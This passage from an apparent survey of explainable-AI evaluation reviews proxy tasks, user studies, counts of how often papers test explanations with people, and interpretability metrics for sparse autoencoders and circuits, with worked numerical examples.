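The boundary between a computed score and a test with people is not always clear. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation as a way to test an explanation that cannot make predictions by itself. People use the explanation to make predictions, which researchers can compare with the model's. The people are not asked for opinions about faithfulness, but their ability to read the explanation affects the score.

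Murdoch and colleagues distinguish descriptive accuracy from relevance. Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures what a model has learned. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem. A computed score can measure descriptive accuracy without participants, but it can stand in for a test of relevance only after somebody has studied that audience.

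### Predicting an untested pairing

Doshi-Velez and Kim listed three open questions about connecting the kinds of evaluation:

- Which proxies are best for which real applications?
- What factors matter when researchers design a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one?
- What factors matter when researchers design proxies for the quality of an explanation?

To help answer these questions, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the matrix of real tasks and explanation methods. In the invented example below, each number is the improvement in users' performance, in percentage points, compared with having no explanation.

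| Task | Reasons for one decision | Graphs of the whole model | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing errors at the bedside | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Moderating social media posts | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Studying a genetic dataset | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Checking loans for discrimination | 3 | untested | 6 |

Graphs average 4.3 points on the three fully tested tasks, lower than similar cases (4.7) and reasons (5). A researcher who went by averages would not try graphs on the loan task.

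Matrix factorisation can use the pattern within the rows to reproduce the whole table from two numbers for each task and two for each method. The pairs for the methods are (3, 0) for reasons, (1, 4) for graphs and (2, 2) for similar cases. The pairs for the tasks are (3, 0) for the bedside task, (2, 0) for moderation and (0, 2) for the genetic study. The score for similar cases on the bedside task is then 3 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 6, as in the table.

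Let the loan task's unknown pair be (*a*, *b*). Reasons produced a gain of 3, so 3*a* = 3 and *a* = 1. Similar cases produced a gain of 6, so 2*a* + 2*b* = 6 and *b* = 2. The predicted gain from graphs is therefore 1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 points, the largest of the three.

The prediction is sensitive to measurement error. If the experiment had measured a gain of 4 points from similar cases instead of 6, *b* would be 1 and the predicted gain from graphs would fall by 4 points to 5. Most of Hase and Bansal's estimates had margins of error at least four times as large as that 2-point difference, which would make a prediction like this almost worthless. Using more tasks and methods would average out some of the error but would require more experiments.

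The calculation also doesn't show what the hidden factors mean. In this example, the first number might represent the need for a quick answer about one case, and the second the need for an overview. But other sets of numbers would produce the same table, for example if every task's first number were doubled and every method's first number halved. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected researchers to guess why certain tasks or methods had similar numbers, test the guess, and repeat.

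They suggested four ways in which tasks might differ in the explanations they need:

- **Global or local.** A scientist may want to know which features generally govern how galaxies form, while a rejected applicant wants the reasons for one loan decision.
- **Area and severity of incompleteness.** The gap may lie in the inputs, the constraints, the costs, the model's internal structure or the training algorithm. With a self-driving car, a person might be generally curious about its decisions, want to check that it drives safely in cities, or have a specific list of sensor inputs that could make it leave the road by 10 centimetres.
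- **Time.** Unlike a clinician at the bedside, someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on an explanation.
- **Expertise.** Users organise information according to what they know. A clinician may already group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions. Experts may even prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, while a hospital ethicist may care mainly about whether the decisions are ethical.

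Simplified experiments on these factors help choose an explanation for a hospital or a bank only if people behave similarly on the simplified task and the real one.

### Do simplified tasks predict real decisions?

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020) tested this with pictures of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

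In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer for 24 plates. They also saw the true fat content, so that the task tested their understanding of the AI and not their knowledge of nutrition. In the other, 102 people decided for themselves whether a plate exceeded the limit, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| Result | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
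| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
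| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred similar plates when they predicted the AI's answers, but preferred ingredient lists when they made the decisions. The simplified task of predicting the AI also did not show the most important difference in performance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar plates were 15 points more accurate in their decisions than people who saw ingredient lists, but the two explanations led to almost the same accuracy at predicting the AI's answers.

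Preferences did not predict performance within the decision task either. People trusted the ingredient lists more, but the lists made them worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference between the tasks comes from attention. People have to read an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when making a decision they can accept the AI's recommendation without reading the explanation. In a follow-up, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. This fits the account, because talking about the explanations probably made people pay more attention to them, but the group was too small to be conclusive.

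The experiments also differed in that only people in the prediction task saw the true fat content, and the explanations were worded slightly differently. The decision task was fairly artificial, since online workers judged photographs with the help of a simulated AI. Buçinca and colleagues class it as application-grounded because ordinary people were the system's intended users. The result is a good reason not to trust simplified tasks automatically, but it can't show how well those tasks predict decisions by doctors or fraud analysts.

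In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy task" for functionally-grounded evaluation, where a formula replaces people. Buçinca and colleagues use the phrase in their title for a task that people do, such as predicting an AI's answer, which is closer to human-grounded evaluation. Their results therefore don't show that sparsity or erasure scores are misleading. Neel Nanda and colleagues, who study the internals of neural networks, use the phrase in a third sense, for a measurable task that lets researchers check their progress towards a larger goal.

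### Replacing the user with an algorithm

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tried to predict which explanations would help people by training a separate machine learning model to stand in for the user, a method they call SimEvals. The researcher chooses a question with a known answer, such as what output a model will give. The simulated user trains on examples that pair the information a participant would see, including the explanation, with the correct answer. The researcher then tests it on new examples. If it does much better with one explanation than another, the first contains more information that helps answer the question.

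They compared the simulated users with people on three questions. For predicting a model's output, they used Hase and Bansal's results on income records. The other two questions were whether raising a given input would raise the model's output, and whether the training data contained a particular error, in which the average age of 38 replaced the real ages of 10% of the people earning more than $50,000. For each of these two, they recruited 80 online workers and assigned 20 to each condition. The explanations included LIME, SHAP, Anchor and a GAM, a model made of separate curves like the readable pneumonia model.

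| Question | Information shown | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model's output be? | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Will raising this input raise the output? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Did the training data contain the error? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
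| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated users correctly identified the explanations that helped people most on each question. SHAP's poor result on the question about raising an input also makes sense, because SHAP divides credit for an output among the inputs, and a positive score for an input doesn't mean that increasing it will increase the output. Suppose a model gives its highest scores to applicants aged 40. An applicant aged 42 may get a positive SHAP score for age because most other ages score lower, but a higher age would lower the output.

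The simulated users poorly predicted how well people would do. With LIME, the simulated user answered almost every question about raising an input correctly, while people were right 69.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues believe that many people, but not all, learned to use LIME. They therefore recommend using simulated users to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the test, and advise against relying on small differences in the simulated users' scores.

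A simulated user also has to use the explanation, which the people judging plates of food could ignore. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also concludes that such simulations cannot yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases also affect human decisions.

The method also does not measure faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a simulated user would quickly learn that highlighted punctuation meant the model was wrong, and would then score very well with a false explanation. Chen and colleagues therefore tell researchers to choose explanations that also do well on measures such as faithfulness and stability.

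### Filling in the matrix

The results for people in the last two questions form a small part of the kind of matrix that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted, although the cells come from simplified tasks. LIME was 20.8 points better than no explanation for predicting the effect of raising an input, but only 7.3 points better than the model's output alone for finding the data error. SHAP was 7.2 points worse on the first question, which was not a significant difference, and 26.7 points better on the second. No single ranking of the methods fits both questions. A single hidden factor could not explain these results, because it would make the gains on the two questions proportional. This supports the view that tasks differ in what they need from explanations, and gives reason to distrust any proxy used to rank methods for all purposes.

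A 2021 paper by Chen, Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SimEvals, proposes a structure that resembles the matrix. It sorts methods into eight groups by the kind of information they give about a model. Its diagram puts these groups at one end and practical uses, such as finding faults in a model or helping people make decisions, at the other. A cloud fills the space between them because few of the connections had good evidence.

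Each group has its own computed measures. For explanations that suggest a change to an input, the most common measure is how often the change alters the output. These measures help researchers improve a method, but researchers still need to test separately how the measures connect to a practical use. SimEvals takes few resources and helps researchers choose which of those tests to run first.

### Ordering the evidence in tiers

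Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose another way to organise the evidence. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers that are meant to require increasingly strong independent evidence:

1. The model predicts well, the interpretation is faithful to it, and the information is relevant to a particular user and task.
2. Independent experts review the results, ideally without knowing which are real findings and which are controls.
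3. The results stay stable after small changes, and different groups of users understand them in the same way.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks and in controlled settings where researchers know the right answer.
5. The interpretation suggests an action, such as a laboratory experiment, and its results confirm the interpretation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted validation with people to come before most computed scores. Sanchez and Yu, who don't cite the 2017 paper, put faithfulness in their lowest tier and expert review above it. This order makes sense for checking whether an explanation is true, since there is little point in asking experts to review one that doesn't describe the model. It makes less sense for checking usefulness, because the lowest tier also requires information to be useful for a specific task, and the fraud experiments needed thousands of reviews to measure that.

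Their main example is iterative random forests, a method that finds combinations of inputs that repeatedly appear together in decision trees. In research on a heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that the method suggested. This is valuable evidence that the findings are true of biology, but five is a small sample, and the experiments test the model as much as the explanation. In the fruit fly research, published experiments already supported 16 of the 20 pairs the method prioritised, which is weaker evidence because it doesn't test new predictions.

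Sanchez and Yu argue that the method is relevant because its predictions concern things biologists care about. They don't report an experiment comparing biologists with and without the explanations.

In practice, a method can also do well on a higher tier without fully meeting the lower ones. Sanchez and Yu rate generative causal testing, a method for studying which concepts activate parts of the brain, as robust on the fifth tier but only partial on the other four. Yu helped develop all four methods they grade, so independent researchers would need to repeat the grading before anyone could use it to compare methods.

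## Did research on explanations follow the paper's recommendations?

Doshi-Velez and Kim closed their paper by asking researchers to match each evaluation to the claim it supports and to describe their work in a common vocabulary. Researchers could do both before the matrix of tasks and methods was filled in. The paper also called for repositories of real tasks. Later surveys show how often researchers test explanations with people, and contain a little evidence about the vocabulary and the repositories.

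### Matching the evaluation to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that a paper's evaluation should match its claim, and compared a mismatch to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy. Researchers who claim to help with a particular application should test their explanations in that application, or with people on a closely related task. If they claim only to optimise a class of models better under some definition of interpretability, they can rely on computed scores.

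Here are two invented claims:

- **"Our algorithm finds rule lists that are as short as earlier ones and predict more accurately."** The researchers report length and accuracy on standard datasets. This passes, because they computed everything they claim.
- **"Our heat maps help radiologists notice when the model is wrong."** The researchers report that erasing the highlighted pixels changes the model's output. This fails, because no radiologist took part. The score is some evidence that the maps are faithful, but radiologists may still ignore or misread a faithful map. To pass, the researchers would have to test radiologists with and without the maps, on cases that include the model's mistakes.

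Researchers can also satisfy the rule by claiming less. The second team's experiment would pass if its paper didn't mention radiologists and claimed only a better erasure score. That paper would be honest, but if everybody wrote papers like it, nobody would learn whether explanations help. The rule is also hard to apply when researchers simply call their model interpretable, since it's unclear what they are claiming.

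Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that better reporting would discourage such vague claims. They asked researchers to state four things:

- how the formalisation of the problem is incomplete;
- whether the evaluation is application-grounded, human-grounded or functionally-grounded;
- which features of the task matter, such as the user's expertise and the time available;
- which features of the method matter, such as the form and number of cognitive chunks.

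In the experiment where clinicians saw heat maps of chest X-rays, the formalisation did not specify which signs a model may rely on, so a model could learn to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. The evaluation was application-grounded, with a partial task. The users were clinicians judging one patient at a time, and the chunks of the explanation were regions of an image. A similar experiment with written rules would differ only in the form of the explanation, so researchers could look there for the cause of a different result.

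Doshi-Velez and Kim also sketched two repositories. One would hold clinical cases in which the system sees the patient's record but lacks some current information that the clinician has. The other would hold cases of possible discrimination in lending, where the system must help a lawyer decide. Ideally, experts hired as evaluators would test new methods on these cases.

### How many papers test explanations with people?

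The earliest count comes from the same year as Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, so it shows roughly where the field started. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, worried that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. They scanned 23 works on the reading list for a workshop on explainable AI, which the organisers had compiled from suggestions. They excluded a survey of cognitive science research and judged five other works off topic. Three of the remaining 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to test, including Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper under its original title. Four of the other 14 used data from experiments with people.

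Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. About 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts, which Nauta and colleagues counted as application-grounded. So about 5% of all the papers, or roughly 16, had an application-grounded study.

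The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these also contained terms such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". They read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested an explanation method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

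In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. The model classified 11% of the papers as claiming a user study and 56% as claiming to test faithfulness. The team answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with the model on 88% of them.

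| Who counted | Which papers | How they looked for tests with people | Share with such a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 research papers from a 2017 reading list | Read the papers | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 conference papers introducing a method, 2014–2020 | Read the main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 conference papers, 2023–2025 | Asked a language model | 11% |
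| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers from the Scopus database | Searched titles and abstracts, then read the matches | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | The 237 on-topic matches | Read the papers | 54% |

### Why do the rates differ so much?

The figures of 0.7% and 54% come from the same 128 papers, divided by different totals. The smaller total includes only papers whose title or abstract has a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms don't include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 radiologists", as well as any experiment described only in the body of a paper.

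Researchers who look specifically for user studies expect that abstracts may not mention them. The screeners for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) kept papers that did not explicitly mention a user study if the results suggested that one had taken place, then checked the full text of 1,346 papers.

The 0.7% is therefore a minimum, because Suh and colleagues counted all 18,001 papers removed by their keyword search as having no human study, without reading them. If 5% of those papers included one, the true share would be 5.6%, eight times the published figure. If 10% did, it would be 10.6%, close to what Moshkovitz and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues accept that their search was imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%.

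The total of 18,254 is also very broad, since it includes any paper that mentions explainable AI in its title or abstract, except reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some of these papers use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which experts can check directly without testing how well people understand the explanations. They think such papers are a small minority.

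The 54%, on the other hand, is too high for the whole field, because it covers only papers that already mentioned something like human testing. Surprisingly, 46% of even these papers had no such test. Some had used data from people to train a system or compared its explanations with human annotations. Others claimed that their models were explainable by design and so needed no experiments, a habit Doshi-Velez and Kim had criticised in 2017.

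Much of the difference between the 22% and the 11% may come from the choice of conferences, so the figures don't show that human testing halved after 2020. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, and their twelve conferences included ones on computer vision and language processing. When Moshkovitz and colleagues separately checked two such conferences in 2025, they got rates of 19% and 20%.

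In the three counts that looked beyond abstracts and did not select papers by their mention of human testing, between 71% and 89% of the papers had no test with people. Not all of these papers necessarily broke the matching rule, since a paper that claims only a better computed score doesn't need participants. Miller and colleagues made the same allowance, particularly for methods in early development.

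To measure how often researchers break the rule, someone would have to record what each paper claims and what it tests. The closest figure comes from research cited in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). Of the recent articles examined, 97% said that the explanations they dealt with serve users, but most had no user study. If the figure is representative, mismatches between claim and evaluation are very common.

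### The quality of the human studies

Suh and colleagues also criticized many of the 128 papers that did test with people. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many didn't disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, so readers can't tell whether participants had a reason to respond favorably. Many recruited college students to test systems meant for doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts, and some that did recruit experts had only two or three.

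The questions were often weak too. Many studies asked little more than whether people found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one contained grammatical errors or flawed logic. The second question is a forced choice, but almost any method would beat such a flawed alternative. Suh and colleagues checked only whether a paper included a human evaluation, so the number of papers with good evidence must be well below 128.

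Nauta and colleagues collected several respectable reasons to avoid testing explanations with people. Some researchers argue that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that describe the network more accurately. Others object that online platforms pay participants badly, or that testing an idea too early can lead researchers to abandon it. The first objection is strong when the claim is that an explanation is faithful to the network, but it does not justify claiming that an explanation helps users without having any of them try it.

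### What researchers do in their own projects

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About two-thirds worked in universities. Nine had used only inherently interpretable models, so the team based its main results on the other 34, who had used post-hoc methods. Respondents could choose more than one answer to most questions.

Fifteen of the 34 said they had checked that the explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge. Thirteen had run sanity checks, 12 had used a quantitative metric, and four had run a user study (seven in the full group of 43). Five of the 34 had not checked but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched their expectations, and three had not checked and weren't sure.

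The small number of user studies is a smaller problem than it seems, because the question was about correctness, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all. On their view, the most common answer, agreement with an expert, is more worrying, because an explanation can agree with an expert and still be unfaithful.

Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 thought the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. They had chosen their methods mostly because they were easy to implement (18) or popular (16), and only 10 cited rigorous research. Each respondent accounts for about three percentage points, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer. The survey is weak evidence of how common these habits are, but it shows that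 they exist among people who work on explanations.

### Did the paper's popularity change practice?

Later researchers adopted the 2017 paper's vocabulary. Nauta and colleagues based their definition of an explanation partly on Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording and used the 2017 categories to classify user studies. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, from 2026, still presents the categories and criticizes researchers for rarely testing explanations with people.

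The paper's effect on what researchers do is harder to find. Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers relying only on anecdotes fell between 2016 and 2020, while the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. They took this as a sign that the field was maturing. But the share with user studies stayed at around 20%, with no clear rise after 2017. Because the number of papers was growing, this still meant more user studies each year. The share might have fallen without the 2017 paper, but there is no way to know.

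Suh and colleagues' results allow a crude test of whether reading a call for human experiments leads researchers to run them. Of their 253 papers, 11 cited Miller and colleagues, who had made such a call. Six of the 11 tested with people, about the same rate as in the rest, so papers citing the advice showed no sign of being more likely to follow it. However, 11 papers are too few to settle the question, and the test concerns a different paper from Doshi-Velez and Kim's. Suh and colleagues also misreported the paper that inspired their work. They wrote that none of the 23 works Miller and colleagues scanned included empirical testing, but four of the on-topic ones did.

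Some later researchers have written their own lists instead of adopting the four reporting items. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items for studies that use feature attribution. Their list covers the mathematical choices behind the scores, such as what the method compares an input with, while the 2017 list focuses on what the explanation is for. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest five requirements: a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. The last is stricter than Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule, which let some papers rely on computed scores. Where such an evaluation isn't possible, Moshkovitz and colleagues would accept a computed score validated against people's performance on the specific task, which is close to the condition Doshi-Velez and Kim set nine years earlier.

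The field seems to have made the least progress on the repositories. Moshkovitz and colleagues still list building "gold standard" datasets and benchmarks for explanations as an open problem. They ask what the field's equivalent would be of ImageNet, the image collection that gave computer vision a common test.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think progress has been slow because researchers develop methods before deciding what the explanations are for, not because of ignorance. In their count, 77% of papers proposed a new method. They also suspect that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because these are slower and more expensive than computed tests. If so, another paper recommending human experiments will probably change little unless conferences also reward such experiments. They ask reviewers to count the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right.

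## How are claims about a network's features and circuits scored?

Researchers who study a network's internals might claim that a feature stands for text in French, or that a circuit makes a model pick the right name in a sentence. They usually support such claims with scores computed without human participants, so most evaluation in this field is functionally-grounded. One reason is that a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand. The field's standards are still evolving, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own evaluation framework.

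### How researchers score a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units for an explanation. According to a popular hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few features at a time. An SAE tries to find these directions. It turns each activation *x*, a list of numbers, into a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros and records how strongly each feature is active. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions in those strengths. Training minimises

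*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z<sub>1</sub>| + |z<sub>2</sub>| + …)*

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the same penalty that sparse linear models use, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly with (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1) at strength 4, or with (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Training also favours a slightly worse reconstruction, because lowering the strength from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but cuts the penalty by 0.005.

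The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 80 to 320 features active at once. That is less than 0.5% of the total, but at least ten times the eight concepts beyond which people became less accurate in the research on vision models.

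Researchers measure the quality of the reconstruction in two main ways. Explained variance compares the squared error with the activations' natural variation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average activation. Loss recovered measures the damage to the language model itself. A language model's loss is its average surprise at the next token, so lower is better. The researcher runs the model normally, then with one layer's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstructions, and then with the same activations replaced by zeros:

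*loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)*

Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 with the SAE and 11.0 with the layer zeroed. The SAE recovers 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%. The percentage is high mainly because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the rise from 3.0 to 3.4 means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token has fallen by a third.

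None of these scores depends on whether anyone can understand the features.

### Does a good reconstruction mean the right features?

These scores rest on the hope that an SAE can rebuild activations well from a few features only if it has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four popular types of SAE, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number active in each activation.

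When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, one of the three, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every activation, and it found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true features, while the other types found 7% to 9%, almost all of which were the most common ones.

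SAEs with the same reconstruction score can therefore differ greatly in the features they recover. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones, but Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to make the task harder.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related problem in vision models. All its SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but other measures suggested the features were still rather opaque.

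### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. An influential early example is Kevin Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang and his colleagues proposed a circuit for it and judged the circuit by three criteria:

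- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone does the task about as well as the whole model.
- **Completeness.** The circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, and check that the two perform similarly afterwards.
- **Minimality.** The circuit contains nothing unnecessary. For each component, researchers look for a situation in which removing it makes a clear difference.

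Completeness matters because GPT-2 Small has backup components that take over when the main ones fail. A circuit that omits the backups can still be faithful, since they do little while the main components work. But if a researcher removes the main components from both the model and the circuit, the model still does fairly well and the circuit fails. Redundancy causes a similar problem for erasure scores.

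Researchers also have to choose a replacement value for a disabled component. In activation patching, they often use the value the component takes on a different input, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the apple, where the right answer is "John". The choice of input partly defines the task. If the other sentence contains a random name instead, the circuit only has to account for why the model ranks "Mary" above a random name.

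Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods in mechanistic interpretability, define faithfulness as

*f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))*

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the other input, and *m(nothing)* is its value when every component has been replaced. Suppose the whole model prefers "Mary" by 4 points, the model with everything replaced prefers "John" by 4 points, and the circuit alone prefers "Mary" by 2.4 points. The faithfulness is (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8.

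A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it omits components that make the model worse at the task. Mueller and colleagues note that this is good when the aim is to find the components that help, but bad when it is to describe everything the model does. They therefore use two scores. For each method, they find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The first score is the area under this curve, which rewards performance. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which measures distance from the model's behaviour, so 0 is best. Both scores cover small circuits as well as large ones, so they combine faithfulness with a form of minimality.

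### What MIB compares

MIB compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Researchers can submit their own methods to a public leaderboard, which uses hidden test examples.

The most direct method replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect, which takes a separate model run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A more accurate version, which repeats the estimate in several steps, generally scored best. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the distance between its circuits' behaviour and the model's was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits.

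Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, to check whether each method picked out the right connections. The direct method had the best distance on GPT-2 Small, 0.02, but on the known circuit it scored only 0.28 out of a perfect 1, worse than the 0.44 for random choice. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it was slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss how they work together. So a method that finds faithful circuits in one model may not find the true circuit in another.

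The other half of MIB scores features. A researcher might propose that certain features in a model represent the carried 1 in an addition. To test this, the researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but gives those features the values they have for 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

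The table shows average scores across the models' layers. For the science questions, the quantities are the correct answer's letter and its position in the list.

| Quantity and model | Directions trained to find it | Plain neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma 2 | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Answer letter, Llama 3.1 | 88 | 85 | 74 |
| Answer position, Gemma 2 | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Answer position, Llama 3.1 | 74 | 69 | 55 |
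| Carried 1, Gemma 2 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Carried 1, Llama 3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 |

The trained directions had an advantage because researchers trained them on examples of the quantity. But the researchers selected neurons and SAE features in the same way, and the SAE features never did better than the neurons. This is awkward because SAEs were developed to provide better units than neurons. The comparison covers only two public collections of SAEs and a few quantities, so other SAEs or tasks might give a different result.

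MIB lets researchers compare methods fairly, which Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted, but its scores don't measure whether people can use the results. A circuit with thousands of connections can be highly faithful but too large for anyone to follow.

### Language models in place of people

Researchers usually score claims about what a feature means with tasks designed for people, but have a language model do the tasks. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 for single neurons. One language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Another uses the explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

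This is forward simulation without people, and the simulator predicts a neuron's activation instead of the model's output. Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "then the judge read verdicts" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 5. The explanation is "people who work in a courtroom", so the simulator predicts 10 for "judge" and 0 for everything else. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.81, a high score, although the explanation misses the neuron's response to "verdicts". Longer texts with many such words would show this gap more clearly.

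Predicting a number for every token is expensive, so later researchers replaced it with simpler questions.

| Test | What the language model sees | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An explanation and a passage | Predict the activation on every token |
| Detection | An explanation and a passage | Say whether the passage activates the feature anywhere |
| Fuzzing | An explanation and a passage with marked tokens | Say whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature |
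| Intruder test | Five passages and no explanation | Pick the one that does not activate the feature |

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, proposed the intruder test because a low score on other tests may come from a bad explanation of a clear feature. They also doubt that every interpretable feature can be described in a sentence. Their test adapts the word intrusion task that Chang and colleagues used on topic models. Four of the five passages activate the feature and have the relevant tokens highlighted, while the fifth, the intruder, has random tokens highlighted.

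All four tests concern when a feature is active and do not show how it affects the model's output. Paulo and Belrose note that researchers need other tests for that, in which they change the feature and observe the effect.

### How well do the scores agree with people?

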